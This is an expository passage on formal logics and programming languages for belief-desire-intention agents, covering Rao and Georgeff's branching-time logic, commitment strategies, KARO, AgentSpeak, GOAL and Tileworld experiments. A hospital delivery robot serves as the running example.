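Both intention trees begin with leaving now, so the robot intends to leave now. The axiom INTEND(does(e)) → does(e) then makes it leave. Here does(e) means that the basic action e comes next on every path, whether or not it succeeds. Meyer and colleagues find this axiom rather strict, since an agent may have good reason to postpone what it intends. Oddly, the axiom also implies that once the robot intends to leave now, the actual tree has no branch on which it stays, so the logic cannot express that it could still have waited.

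### Three realism conditions

Rao and Georgeff require every belief tree to have a goal tree inside it, and every goal tree to have an intention tree inside it. They call this strong realism. It makes the following axiom valid:

GOAL(optional ψ) → BEL(optional ψ)

If the robot has the goal that ψ be an option, then each of its belief trees contains a goal tree with a path on which ψ holds. That path also belongs to the belief tree, so ψ is an option there too. Since this is true of every belief tree, the robot believes that ψ is an option.

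The argument fails for claims of inevitability, because removing branches can make something inevitable that was not inevitable before. Tree g2 has only one branch, on which the medicine arrives on time. Tree b2 has that branch and another on which the medicine arrives late. The robot therefore has the goal that on-time delivery be inevitable, but believes only that it is possible.

Cohen and Levesque's principle, BEL p → GOAL p, seems to run in the opposite direction. Meyer and colleagues warn against reading the two principles as converses, because Cohen and Levesque's linear-time logic cannot express options. Cohen and Levesque obtain goal worlds by discarding some of the belief worlds, so anything true in all the belief worlds is also true in all the goal worlds, and everything believed becomes a goal. Rao and Georgeff obtain a goal tree by discarding branches of a belief tree, so any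 option in the goal tree was already in the belief tree.

Rao and Georgeff, in *BDI Agents*, a later paper that connects the logic to working systems, compare both conditions with a weaker one.

| Name in Rao and Georgeff | Condition | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Realism (Cohen and Levesque) | Every goal world is a belief world | If the agent believes something, it has it as a goal |
| Strong realism | Every belief tree has a goal tree inside it | If the agent has the goal that something be an option, it believes that it is an option |
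| Weak realism | At least one world is both a goal world and a belief world | If the agent has something as a goal, it does not believe the opposite to be inevitable |

The names are unreliable. Meyer and colleagues use "strong realism" for Cohen and Levesque's condition as well as for Rao and Georgeff's.

Strong realism is very demanding when the robot is uncertain. Suppose the robot charges its battery until eleven and still doesn't know whether the lift works. Tree b2 now has no branch on which it both arrives by noon and stays out of the ward, so no goal tree inside b2 can contain such a delivery. The robot cannot have a punctual, permitted delivery as its goal, even if it is nearly certain that the lift works. A porter would take the corridor and hope. Weak realism lets the robot do the same, because b1 still contains that option.

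In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff set out twelve systems by combining the ways two sets of worlds can be related with the ways two trees can be related. They doubt that a single set of axioms suits every agent, and leave the choice of system to the designer.

### Asymmetry and side effects

Under Bratman's asymmetry thesis, an agent can rationally intend something without believing that it will happen, but not while believing that it will not happen. The robot at ten o'clock fits this pattern because it intends to deliver by noon without believing that it inevitably will, and strong realism would rule out the intention if the robot believed delivery by noon impossible.

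But Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics*, concede that their first logic models only a weak form of the thesis. One weakness, shown by the robot at eleven, is that strong realism forbids an agent from intending something it is unsure can be done, which Bratman's thesis allows. Cohen and Levesque's condition does better here, since a goal can be true in all the goal worlds and false in some of the other belief worlds, but it turns everything the agent expects into a goal.

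Weak realism avoids both faults. Rao and Georgeff report in *BDI Agents* that all the properties they wanted hold if the sets of belief, desire and intention worlds overlap in pairs. But the three sets need not share a world. Suppose the robot believes it has time to deliver either medicine or linen, but not both. Its goal is to deliver the linen, and it intends to deliver the medicine. One world fits its beliefs and goal, another fits its beliefs and intention, and a third, which it believes impossible, fits its goal and intention, but no world fits all three. A designer who wants intentions to serve goals that the agent believes it can still reach needs a stronger rule.

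The branching logic prevents side effects from becoming intentions by allowing extra trees. Every belief tree must have a goal tree inside it, but a goal tree need not lie inside any belief tree, and the same holds between goal trees and intention trees. The model can therefore include an extra goal tree and intention tree in which the robot delivers the medicine silently. The robot still intends the delivery, which happens in every intention tree, but it does not intend to wake the patients, because they stay asleep in one of those trees. Unlike Cohen and Levesque's solution, this works even if the robot always believes that delivering the medicine will wake them.

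The extra tree represents something the robot believes impossible, and no axiom requires it. If the only intention trees are i1 and i2, which lie inside belief trees full of noise, the robot does intend to wake the patients. The logic therefore allows an agent not to intend side effects but does not ensure this. Agents also still intend the logical consequences of what they intend, so a robot that intends to deliver the medicine also intends to deliver the medicine or flood the ward.

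### Three commitment strategies

A commitment strategy states when an agent may drop an intention. In the formulas below, φ W ψ ("φ weak until ψ") means that φ holds until ψ does, or forever if ψ never comes true, and p stands for "the patient received the medicine before noon".

**Blind:** INTEND(inevitable Fp) → inevitable(INTEND(inevitable Fp) W BEL p)

**Single-minded:** INTEND(inevitable Fp) → inevitable(INTEND(inevitable Fp) W (BEL p ∨ ¬BEL(optional Fp)))

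**Open-minded:** INTEND(inevitable Fp) → inevitable(INTEND(inevitable Fp) W (BEL p ∨ ¬GOAL(optional Fp)))

A blind agent keeps its intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent may also drop the intention when it no longer believes success is an option, and an open-minded agent may also drop it when success is no longer one of its goals.

At eleven the robot learns that the lift has failed. What it does next depends on its strategy and on the other circumstances.

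| Circumstances | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift broken, ward door open | Keeps the intention | Keeps it, because the ward route would still be on time | Keeps it, unless it gives up the goal |
| Lift broken, ward door locked | Keeps it | Drops it | Drops it |
| Doctor cancels the treatment, ward door open | Keeps it | Keeps it | Drops it once delivery is no longer a goal |

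The ward route counts as an option because "optional" covers whatever the robot can physically do, whether or not the rules allow it. A single-minded robot therefore keeps its intention when the forbidden route is the only one left. To prevent this, the designer has to put the ban into the content of the intention, so that the robot intends to deliver on time without entering the ward.

By strong realism, an agent that intends a delivery must believe that the delivery is an option. So even when the door is locked, the blind robot must go on believing that the medicine can still arrive by noon, as long as it keeps its intention. *BDI Agents* accordingly describes a blindly committed agent as one that refuses any change in its beliefs or desires that would conflict with its commitments.

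Rao and Georgeff also suggest mixing the strategies. An agent could be open-minded about its ends and single-minded about the means. The robot would then drop the task if the doctor cancelled the treatment, but would not plan again just because it found a slightly faster corridor. Because the strategies are separate axioms, an objection such as Singh's, that an agent is allowed too few grounds for giving up an intention, applies to one strategy and not to the account of intention itself. How often an agent should reconsider in practice has to be determined by experiment.

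### What commitment guarantees

None of the strategies alone implies that the robot succeeds, because weak until allows an agent to keep an intention for ever. Rao and Georgeff rule this out with an axiom of no infinite deferral:

INTEND φ → inevitable F ¬INTEND φ

Every intention eventually ends. A blind agent may drop its intention to achieve p only when it believes p, so it will inevitably come to believe p. A single-minded agent will too, if it keeps believing that success is possible until it believes it has succeeded. An open-minded agent will if it keeps the goal for that long. If the agent is also competent, meaning that its beliefs are true, then p itself comes true. Rao and Georgeff note that real agents can hardly meet this condition for beliefs about the future, but that true beliefs about the present are enough.

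This result is weaker than it looks. If the blind robot is at the junction with the lift broken and the ward door locked until the afternoon, the axioms still imply that it will one day believe it delivered the medicine before noon. With competence added, they imply that it really did deliver the medicine before noon. The axioms have these implications only because they exclude every model in which a blind robot is stuck. Singh found the same fault in Cohen and Levesque's theorem about success.

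The axiom of no infinite deferral also needs repair, because it would force the robot to give up a standing intention to keep out of the isolation ward. Rao and Georgeff notice this problem with such intentions, which they call maintenance goals, and suggest limiting the axiom to formulas about actions "if necessary". Some limit is necessary even without maintenance goals, because in this logic an agent intends every logical truth at every moment. The robot therefore always intends that the lift either works or does not. The unrestricted axiom requires this intention to end, so no model of the logic can satisfy the axiom.

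Rao and Georgeff list two other weaknesses. The proofs never use the axiom that links intending to acting, so the conclusion is the same for a robot that never acts intentionally. The extra conditions for single-minded and open-minded agents are facts about the future that an agent cannot bring about by deciding to.

They therefore prove a further theorem, about a single-minded agent that performs only intended actions. The theorem assumes that the agent intends one basic action at every moment, and that if it believes the action can leave success within reach, it can still believe this after performing the action. Such an agent inevitably comes to believe that it has succeeded. Rao and Georgeff present the second assumption as reasonable in a world free of surprises. If a robot enters a lift expecting to reach the third floor and gets stuck between floors, it loses its belief and the theorem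 no longer applies. Although the agent now has to act, the proof uses the earlier theorem and so still depends heavily on no infinite deferral, the assumption that intentions eventually end.

### The Little Nell problem

The computer scientist Drew McDermott posed this problem in 1982. Nell is tied to the railway tracks with a train approaching, and Dudley has time to untie her. He forms the intention to do so and, confident that he will succeed, believes that she will be safe. But there is no point in intending what will happen anyway, so he drops the intention, and the train kills her.

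In *The Little Nell Problem*, Thomason (2016) finds two plausible principles behind the story. The first is that an agent who intends something believes it will happen. The second is that an agent should drop an intention if the outcome will happen without it. Dudley applies the second principle crudely, because he counts the results of his own rescue as things that will happen anyway.

In the branching logic, Dudley's intention implies only the belief that Nell's safety is an option. Meyer and colleagues write out the rule that would cause the trouble, with s for "Nell is safe":

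INTEND(inevitable Fs) → inevitable(INTEND(inevitable Fs) U BEL(optional Fs))

This means that Dudley keeps his intention only until he believes there is some way for Nell to be safe. It is not valid, because Nell dies on other branches and he has no reason to drop the intention. Even if Dudley were confident enough to believe her safety inevitable, no commitment strategy would release him for that reason alone.

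Cohen and Levesque get the same result with linear time, because expecting success does not end a persistent goal. Both approaches avoid the Little Nell problem by having no rule that drops an intention when the outcome will happen anyway. Thomason objects that Cohen and Levesque's agents keep their intentions too long. Suppose Alex intends to buy beer for the weekend, and then a friend says she will bring some. He should drop his plan, although buying beer is still possible. A single-minded Alex goes to the shop anyway. An open-minded Alex can stay at home if buying beer is no longer his goal, but the logic does not explain why the friend's promise should change his goals.

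Under Thomason's own rule, an agent should drop an intention if it believes the goal would be achieved even if the agent acted on none of its plans for achieving it. Dudley keeps his intention because Nell would die if he stayed at home to cook breakfast. Thomason argues that a planning program could check this by working out what would happen if it carried on with the plans it already had.

Trees have an advantage over lines here. In a linear logic, one might express the rule as "if I never act, she will be safe". Dudley is sure that he will act, so the "if" part is false in all his belief worlds and the sentence is trivially true. He drops the intention, and the problem returns. In a branching logic, his belief trees still contain the branches on which he cooks breakfast and Nell dies, so the sentence "on every path where I never act, she will be safe" is false and he sets off.

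This version is too cautious for Alex. On some branch his friend forgets the beer, so the sentence is false for him too, and so he still goes shopping. Thomason raises this difficulty against a 1985 proposal by Andrew Haas, in which Dudley's reason for acting is that Nell *might* die. A proper treatment of "if I didn't act" has to ignore remote branches, and the 1991 logic has no means of distinguishing them from likely ones.

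Thomason leaves open a puzzle in which two rescuers each promise to save Nell if the other does not. If each relies on the other's promise, both stay at home. If each also works out that the other will do this, both set off, and after another round of reasoning both go home again. Two delivery robots that had made the same promise and had no radio would face the same difficulty.

### Deciding what follows

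The 1991 language has quantifiers, and Rao and Georgeff did not try to find a complete set of axioms for it. Because it contains all of predicate logic, no general procedure can decide what follows in it. For practical use they turned to propositional versions, and in *Decision procedures for BDI logics* (1998) they gave axioms and decision procedures for a family of them.

The procedures use tableaux, testing whether a formula is valid by systematically trying to build a model in which it is false. If every attempt leads to a contradiction, the formula is valid. Adding the attitudes to the temporal logic does not raise the worst-case complexity of deciding satisfiability, which is exponential time for CTL, a simpler relative of CTL*, and doubly exponential time for CTL*.

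In 2000, Klaus Schild showed that the basic theory can be expressed in the propositional μ-calculus, a logic that computer scientists already used for concurrent programs. One can treat each pair of a world and a moment as a state in a single network, with one kind of link for a step forward in time and one each for belief, goal and intention. The μ-calculus has operators for following a link and for repeating a condition until nothing changes. For example, one can find the states where optional Fp is true by starting with those where p holds and repeatedly adding the states one time step before any in the set, until the set stops growing.

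The μ-calculus can express strictly more than the branching-time BDI logic, and deciding its formulas is no harder in the worst case than deciding those of CTL. Some BDI formulas are still slow to decide, because they become much longer when translated into the μ-calculus. This growth is unavoidable, since deciding CTL* formulas takes doubly exponential time and deciding μ-calculus formulas takes only exponential time. Schild's result also supplied an axiom system for Rao and Georgeff's full theory. It also shows that the attitudes are mathematically just more labelled links, and that only the conditions placed on one of them make it an intention.

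In model checking, by contrast, a program tests whether a formula is true in a given model. Rao and Georgeff published a polynomial-time method in 1993 that required each world to have finitely many moments. La Torre and Parlato (2020), in *On the Model-Checking of Branching-time Temporal Logic with BDI Modalities*, object that this excludes systems designed to run indefinitely. They describe each world by a finite diagram with loops, and each accessibility relation by a finite automaton, a machine that reads the events so far and outputs which worlds are accessible.

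Rao and Georgeff's example is a household robot that fetches beer and answers the door. Four worlds cover whether there is beer in the refrigerator and whether somebody is at the door, and the robot initially considers all four possible. If it comes back without beer, the automaton removes the two worlds with beer. In this model, whenever the robot believes there is beer, it can bring one back, but it will not always do so.

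La Torre and Parlato prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete for both CTL and CTL* with the three attitudes, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The attitudes change the classification only for CTL, which can be checked in polynomial time without them. The method for CTL with attitudes takes time exponential in the number of worlds, and ten independent yes-or-no uncertainties already produce 1,024 worlds. La Torre and Parlato tested a prototype on only a handful of small examples. Bulling and Hindriks regard the complexity of some well-known agent logics as prohibitive in practice, and look for fragments of a linear-time version with lower complexity.

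### Accessible worlds and actual machines

A further objection is that the trees correspond to nothing in a machine. For knowledge, the standard answer is that an engineer can work out from the program which situations a robot cannot distinguish using its memory and sensors. In *Observation-based Model for BDI-Agents*, Su, Sattar and colleagues accept Schild's reduction but point out that it was still unclear how to obtain the relations for belief, desire and intention from a given program.

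Rao and Georgeff give a partial reply in *Deliberation and Its Role in the Formation of Intentions*, another 1991 paper, which shows how to turn a decision tree into possible worlds. A decision tree contains the agent's choices, chance events with probabilities, and payoffs at the ends. The method removes each chance event by copying the tree once for each outcome. For the robot, the chance event is whether the lift works, and the copies are b1 and b2. The probabilities then go into the belief relation, the payoffs go into the desire relation, and the branches that the agent's decision rule selects form the intention trees.

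The decision rule has to work on the original tree. If it picked the best branch in each copy separately, it might choose to charge until eleven in b1 and to leave now in b2. A robot that does not know about the lift could not follow both instructions.

*BDI Agents* applies this reading to OASIS, an air-traffic system then in trials on live radar data at Sydney airport, with up to seventy or eighty agents running at once. For an agent guiding one aircraft, each possible wind speed at a point on the route gives a belief world, and the available speeds and altitudes give the branches. The desire worlds contain only the branches that reach the airport at the desired time, and the intention worlds contain the best of those, judged by fuel consumption and the aircraft's performance. The agent that sequences the landings is single-minded. It keeps to its schedule until all the aircraft have landed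 or it no longer believes the next one can arrive on time, so a change in the wind need not trigger a new calculation.

This shows that engineers can give the trees a concrete meaning, but OASIS does not store them. It stores simple facts about the present, a library of prewritten plans, and stacks of the plans it is carrying out. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that a system reasoning directly in the full logic would be too slow to act, and they treat a stack of plans as a simpler substitute for the intention worlds. The designer knows how the stack relates to the trees, but the logic has no rule for deriving the trees from it.

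Su and colleagues begin with the program instead. They describe an agent by three sets of the program's possible runs: those the agent considers possible, those it desires, and those in which it acts on its intentions. The agent believes φ if, on the runs it considers possible, φ is true at every point it cannot distinguish from the present. In their example, a robot that believes a room is dirty considers possible the runs that begin with a dirty room, and desires those among them in which the room eventually becomes clean. For agents with perfect memory and a shared clock, this logic has a complete proof system, and existing model-checking techniques work for it.

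The desired runs must belong to the runs that the agent considers possible, so the agent also desires whatever it believes, and the fire drill is again a "goal". If an agent observes something that fits none of its belief runs, it believes everything, including contradictions. Su and colleagues deal with this by giving the agent several sets of belief runs in a fixed order, and the agent uses the first set that fits what it observes.

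Their model ties the attitudes to computations that a machine could perform, but it takes the sets of believed, desired and intended runs as given. The designer supplies a separate small program to generate each set. An engineer examining an unfamiliar robot could work out from its memory and sensors what it is able to know, but would still have to decide which of its possible runs to count as intended.

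## KARO, GOAL and AgentSpeak: from logic to running program

If a robot keeps a list of its commitments, an engineer does not have to work out which of its possible runs count as intended. KARO (knowledge, abilities, results and opportunities) is a logic that contains such a list. AgentSpeak and GOAL are programming languages that store goals or commitments as data.

### What the robot can do

KARO is a dynamic logic, meaning its formulas describe actions and their results. An action may be a single step, a sequence, a test, a choice or a repetition, as in an ordinary programming language. The logic has the usual operators K for knowledge and B for belief, and an operator D for desire. The formula ABLE α means the agent is able to do α, and ⟨α⟩φ means it has the opportunity to do α with φ as a result.

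Ability belongs to the agent and opportunity to its circumstances. A hospital robot with a flat battery in front of an open door has the opportunity to go through but not the ability. With a full battery and a locked door, it has the ability but not the opportunity. Meyer and colleagues, whose handbook chapter presents the logic, define "can" as knowing that one has both:

CAN(α, φ) = K(ABLE α ∧ ⟨α⟩φ)

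The robot has to know this of a particular action. Suppose one of two codes opens the medicine cupboard and the robot doesn't know which. It cannot open the cupboard by entering just one of them, because it doesn't know of either code that it would work. It can open the cupboard by entering the first code and then, if the door stays shut, the second.

The definition works best when an action has only one possible outcome in a given situation. If α has several possible outcomes, ⟨α⟩φ requires only that at least one of them makes φ true, so by this definition anyone who knows how to buy a lottery ticket can win the lottery.

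A goal is something that is not yet true, that the agent desires and that it could bring about. If ◇φ means that some finite sequence of single steps, each within the agent's ability and opportunity, would lead to φ, the definitions are:

GOAL φ = ¬φ ∧ Dφ ∧ ◇φ

INTEND(α, φ) = CAN(α, φ) ∧ K(GOAL φ)

Meyer and colleagues call the second attitude a *possible* intention because the agent has not yet committed itself to anything. They acknowledge that the first definition is simplified, since it counts every unfulfilled desire within reach as a goal, while one might require the agent to select its goals from among its desires.

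In the earlier example of the robot at the junction at ten o'clock, let p stand for "the patient received the medicine before noon". If the robot takes the corridor now, it will be on time whether or not the lift works. It therefore knows that leaving now leads to p, and CAN(leave now, p) is true. It is carrying the only dose, so it knows that p is still false. It also desires p, and therefore possibly intends to leave now in order to make p true.

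If the robot charges its battery until eleven, it will be on time only if the lift works. It doesn't know whether the lift works, so in KARO's sense it cannot deliver on time by that plan and cannot intend to. KARO is as restrictive here as Rao and Georgeff's strong realism. The route through the isolation ward meets all the conditions, because the definitions of ability and opportunity don't include the hospital's rules.

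Side effects do not automatically become goals in KARO, because it places no condition on the worlds that the agent desires. The robot can believe that delivering means waking patients and desire the delivery without desiring to wake them. Logical consequences are harder to avoid. If the robot desires a delivery, it also desires that either a delivery or a flood happen, and this is also a goal as long as neither has happened.

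Defining intention in terms of knowledge instead of belief makes it very strict. If a nurse might already have given the patient a dose from the ward's own stock, the robot does not know that p is false, so it cannot intend the delivery even if it is almost certain that she hasn't.

### Editing the agenda

The agent's commitments are on an agenda, a list of actions. COM α means that α is on it. Two special actions edit the list:

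- commit(α) adds α to the agenda. It succeeds only if the agent possibly intends α for the sake of some result.
- uncommit(α) removes α. The agent has the opportunity to do this whenever α is on the agenda, but it has the *ability* only if INTEND(α, φ) is false for every φ.

In most logics of action, an action moves the agent from one world to another within a fixed model. In KARO an action can also change the model, including the agent's beliefs and agenda, which is how the logic represents a change of mind.

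It follows that an agent cannot drop an action it still intends. Suppose the robot has committed itself to leaving now and still possibly intends to do so for the sake of p. Then INTEND(leave now, p) is true. The robot has the ability to uncommit only if INTEND(leave now, φ) is false for every φ, so it cannot uncommit.

Now suppose a flood closes the corridor. The robot no longer knows that it can make the trip, so it no longer possibly intends the trip for any result, and it regains the ability to uncommit. It still has the opportunity to uncommit, because the trip is on its agenda. An agent in this logic knows what it does and does not know and what it has committed itself to, so the robot knows that it has both the ability and the opportunity, and it can remove the trip. It can do the same if the doctor cancels the treatment and the robot stops desiring the delivery, unless the trip also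 serves another goal, such as returning a wheelchair.

Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal depends partly on the future. In KARO, whether the robot can drop a commitment depends on its present knowledge, desires and abilities. Meyer and colleagues describe this as "much 'more computable'", and they are right that a designer could in principle check it without knowing what happens later. The check may still be slow, because it involves determining whether the action serves any purpose.

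The result is also weaker than what people ordinarily mean by persistence. KARO describes what would follow if the agent did something, but has no operator for what the agent actually does. The robot keeps its commitment only on the further assumption that agents never do what they are unable to do. After the flood, the robot can remove the trip from its agenda, but nothing requires it to.

The rule makes it too hard to change means. If a faster corridor opens at half past ten, the robot cannot take the old route off its agenda, because that route would still get the medicine there on time and so the robot still possibly intends it. It can add the new route, because commit(α) requires only that the robot possibly intends α, not that α fits with what is already on the agenda. The agenda then contains two trips for one dose of medicine. Bratman's filter, which rules out options that conflict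 with existing plans, would have to be added as a condition on commit.

KARO does better with conditional plans. If the robot is committed to "if the lift works, take the lift, otherwise take the ramp" and learns that the lift works, it is then committed to taking the lift. If it is committed to one action followed by another, it is committed to the first, and it knows that after the first it will still be committed to the second.

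### The interpreter loop

Reasoning in a full logic is too slow for a robot that has to act. In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff therefore recommend using theorem provers to reason about an agent's behaviour before it runs, and running the agent itself on a simpler loop.

Their first version of the loop stays close to the theory. In each cycle, the system generates options, deliberates, updates its intentions, executes an action if one is due and collects new events. It then drops the goals and intentions it has achieved, and those that have become impossible. These last two steps amount to single-minded commitment. But the loop assumes that the agent has access to every logical consequence of its beliefs, which no program can compute in general.

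The Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which Georgeff and Amy Lansky introduced in 1987, makes the loop practical by having people write the plans in advance. In 1996 Rao reduced PRS to a small language, AgentSpeak(L), now usually called AgentSpeak. He observed that the logics were so complex that builders had treated beliefs, desires and intentions as data structures instead of modal operators, and he gave a formal account of programs that do this.

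de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, in *BDI Agent Architectures*, a survey of three decades of such systems, reduce the loop to four steps:

1. Update the queue of events, which holds new goals and new observations.
2. Update the beliefs.
3. Select plans that respond to the events, and add them to the intentions.
4. Execute one step of one intention.

A plan has a trigger, a context and a body. The following three plans, in the style of AgentSpeak, would let the hospital robot deliver medicine it already has:

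```
+!delivered(P) : carrying(P)   <- ?ward(P, W); !at(W); hand_over(P).
+!at(W)        : lift(working) <- ride_lift(W); drive_to(W).
+!at(W)        : lift(broken)  <- climb_ramp(W); drive_to(W).
```

P and W are variables for a patient and a ward, and carrying(P) means the robot has P's medicine. The trigger "+!delivered(P)" is the arrival of a goal to deliver to P. The context, after the colon, is what the robot must believe for the plan to be suitable. In the body, "?" looks something up in the robot's beliefs, "!" sets a subgoal, and the remaining steps are actions.

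Suppose the robot believes that it is carrying Ann's medicine, that she is in ward 4 and that the lift works.

| Cycle | Event | Plan selected | Step executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A nurse's computer sends the goal delivered(ann) | The first plan, which starts a new intention | Look up Ann's ward |
| 2 | None | None | Set the subgoal at(ward4) |
| 3 | The subgoal at(ward4) | The second plan, which goes on top of the first | Ride the lift |
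| 4 | None | None | Drive to ward 4; the second plan is complete |
| 5 | None | None | Hand over the medicine; the intention is complete |

An intention is a stack of plans, with the plan for the current subgoal on top. The robot commits to reaching ward 4 before choosing a route, much as Bratman's planner decides to buy a book before deciding how to pay. If the lift breaks down between the second and third cycles, the robot updates its beliefs before selecting a plan, so it takes the ramp.

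If the lift breaks down while the robot is inside, a step of its chosen plan fails. In AgentSpeak, this can make the whole intention fail, even though the robot could still use the ramp. Unless the programmer has written a recovery plan, the robot then gives up sooner than a single-minded agent would.

The programmer has to fill other gaps. The loop does not check in advance that the robot will have a suitable plan for every subgoal. If the belief about the lift is missing, neither plan for reaching the ward applies. A request from the laundry starts a second stack, and since the loop executes one step of one intention at a time, the robot might drive to the basement between two steps of the delivery. The program does not represent the noon deadline. de Silva and colleagues describe an extension, AgentSpeak(RT), that gives goals deadlines and priorities and, when the agent cannot meet every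 deadline, pursues a set of goals with the highest priority.

Rao and Georgeff report that changing the pilots' tactics in an air-combat simulator took two months when the tactics were written as FORTRAN rules, but less than a day when they were written as BDI plans. The comparison comes from the system's developers and doesn't show whether another high-level language would have helped as much. It does fit the design, since programmers can add a plan without changing existing ones.

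### What becomes of desires and intentions

In most of these languages, beliefs are a list of simple facts about the present. As de Silva and colleagues explain, a program often treats a missing fact as false. The robot then cannot tell a broken lift from one it knows nothing about, whereas in the logics of belief it can believe neither that the lift works nor that it is broken. Some languages, including Jason, a widely used version of AgentSpeak, also let the agent store the belief that something is false.

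Desires become goals of two kinds. A *declarative* goal, or goal to be, describes a state of the world, and the agent drops it once it believes that state holds. A *procedural* goal, or goal to do, is closer to an instruction to run a suitable plan, and a change in the agent's beliefs does not by itself remove it. Jason and PRS use procedural goals, so naming the goal "delivered" in the example does not make the robot drop it when it learns that the medicine has been delivered. If a nurse gives Ann the medicine at eleven and tells the robot, it still drives to the ward unless the programmer has added a check.

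Koen Hindriks and others designed GOAL around declarative goals. In de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues, in *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, the language's mental state is a pair of databases, one of beliefs and one of goals, which must meet these conditions:

- The beliefs are consistent with each other.
- The agent does not already believe any of its goals.
- Each goal is consistent in itself.
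- If the agent has a goal φ and φ logically implies ψ, then ψ is also a goal, unless the agent believes ψ or ψ violates one of the other conditions.

The second condition removes the delivery from the goal database as soon as the robot believes that Ann has her medicine. By default, GOAL agents are blindly committed, which means they drop a goal only when they believe it has been achieved. A robot that missed a noon deadline would therefore keep the goal of delivering before noon, because the conditions don't require goals to be consistent with the agent's beliefs. The programmer has to add an instruction to drop it.

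A consequence counts as a goal only if it follows from a single goal. An agent may have the goals of being at home and of being at the cinema without having the goal of being in both places at once. Bratman allows this for desires but not for intentions, so in this respect entries in the goal database are more like desires.

The same restriction deals with expected side effects. Even if the robot always believes that delivering means waking patients, this is not a logical truth, so the belief never makes waking patients a goal. "Delivery or a flood" still counts as a goal because it follows logically from delivery.

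| Event | KARO | AgentSpeak | GOAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot forms a commitment | It adds an action to its agenda | It starts a stack of plans | It adds a state to its goal database |
| It learns that a nurse has delivered the medicine | It can remove the trip, unless the trip serves another goal | It carries on, unless the programmer added a check | It drops the goal automatically |
| The doctor cancels the treatment | It can remove the trip once it stops desiring the delivery | It carries on, unless the programmer added a check | It keeps the goal, unless the program drops it |

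### Proofs about programs and logics

To prove that a program obeys a law about belief and intention, one must first define what the program believes and intends. Vieira, Moreira and colleagues (2011), in *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication in an Agent-Oriented Programming*, show why this matters for machines that exchange messages. Standard accounts of agent communication describe a message by the mental states of its sender and receiver. For example, a machine that tells another that the lift is broken must believe that it is. But if the sender is an old lift controller with an added communication layer, nobody has specified what it would mean for that program to believe something, so nobody can check whether it follows the standard.

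Vieira and colleagues avoid the problem by limiting their formal account to AgentSpeak and describing how a received message changes the agent's stored data. What the agent then does depends on its plans.

*Proving BDI properties of agent-oriented programming languages* (Bordini and Moreira, 2004) defines belief, desire and intention in terms of AgentSpeak's operational semantics, the formal rules that determine how a program moves from one state to the next. Bordini and Moreira then establish which of nine principles that Rao and Georgeff derived from Bratman's asymmetry thesis are satisfied by AgentSpeak agents. Such definitions also make the programs easier to check by machine. Bordini, Fisher and colleagues translate AgentSpeak into the input languages of existing model checkers and state the properties to be checked in a simplified BDI logic.

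Whether an AgentSpeak agent satisfies a principle of this kind depends on how desire and intention are defined. One such principle is that an agent desires whatever it intends. Suppose the robot desires a goal while the goal is in the event queue, and intends it once a plan for it is on a stack. The robot then breaks the rule, because selecting the plan removes the goal from the queue, which ends the desire just as the intention begins. If every intended goal also counts as desired, the same program obeys the rule automatically. A proof about AgentSpeak is therefore informative only if there are independent reasons to accept the definitions.

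In *GOAL Agents Instantiate Intention Logic*, Hindriks and van der Hoek (2008) argue that the gap between agent logics and agent programs is smaller than people think. They prove that GOAL's verification logic, which is used to prove that GOAL programs behave correctly, can be embedded in Cohen and Levesque's logic. An embedding is a translation that preserves which conclusions follow from which premises, so one can use a fragment of Cohen and Levesque's logic to prove facts about GOAL programs. In *A verification logic for goal agents*, Hindriks also aims for a logic that characterises such programs completely.

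Meyer and colleagues call the correspondence almost perfect, but it does not cover the whole theory of intention. The main difference they identify is that GOAL cannot express the persistence of intentions. The two databases record that delivery is a goal now, but not how long it will remain one. A GOAL agent may well persist, because the interpreter removes only achieved goals by default, but this persistence comes from the interpreter and the program's instructions and is not part of the agent's goal.

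A second difference is that the mental state in GOAL contains no plans, and the agent chooses each action afresh from its current beliefs and goals. It is committed to its ends but not to any particular means of achieving them. A GOAL robot at the junction has no stored decision to take the corridor, so it saves time on deliberation only if its rules for choosing actions are quick to apply.

### Bold and cautious agents

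How committed an agent should be depends on how quickly its surroundings change and how long it takes to think. None of these proofs determines the right level of commitment, so researchers turned to simulation to study it. *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a simulated robot in a simulated world that changes unpredictably, and the experimenter can adjust both. Pollack and Ringuette hypothesized that the best strategy for deciding when to deliberate would depend largely on the environment.

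*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) tested this in a simplified Tileworld. The agent moves around a grid with obstacles. Holes appear at random, each worth a certain number of points, and disappear after a while. The agent earns a hole's points by reaching it before it disappears. Its effectiveness is its score divided by the total value of the holes that appeared.

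The experiments varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent, how long planning took and how often the agent reconsidered. A bold agent carries out its whole plan before reconsidering, while a cautious agent reconsiders after every step.

All the agents became less effective as the world changed faster. When it changed slowly, bold agents did better, because cautious ones spent time reconsidering plans that were still good. When it changed quickly, cautious agents tended to do better, because they noticed when a hole disappeared or a better one appeared, while bold agents kept heading for holes that were no longer there.

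How often the hospital robot should deliberate depends on how long deliberation takes and how often errands are cancelled. Suppose an errand has ten one-minute stages and each round of deliberation takes one minute. A bold robot, which deliberates once, needs 11 minutes, while a cautious robot, which deliberates before every stage, needs 20. If a fraction q of errands is cancelled halfway through, the cautious robot stops those after 10 minutes, but the bold robot carries on to the end. Both complete the same errands, in an average of 11 minutes for the bold robot and 20 − 10q for the cautious one, so the cautious robot is faster only if more than nine errands in ten are cancelled. If deliberation takes six seconds, the averages are 10.1 and 11 − 5.5q minutes, and the cautious robot is faster once more than about one errand in six is cancelled.

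Experiments in Tileworld can establish this kind of dependence. They give good evidence that no single degree of commitment is rational for all agents, and they support Bratman's claim that an agent with limited time can gain by not reconsidering. The particular effectiveness values do not carry over to a hospital, because they depend on the size of the grid and how many holes appear, and a single agent may be unable to reach all the holes however well it plans.

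The simulation also leaves out one of Bratman's two reasons for having intentions, which is that other people rely on them. No other agent in Kinny and Georgeff's world plans around where the robot is going. A nurse who expects the medicine before noon is worse off if the robot changes its plan, even if the change improves the robot's own score. The experiments therefore probably understate the value of commitment for a machine that works with people.

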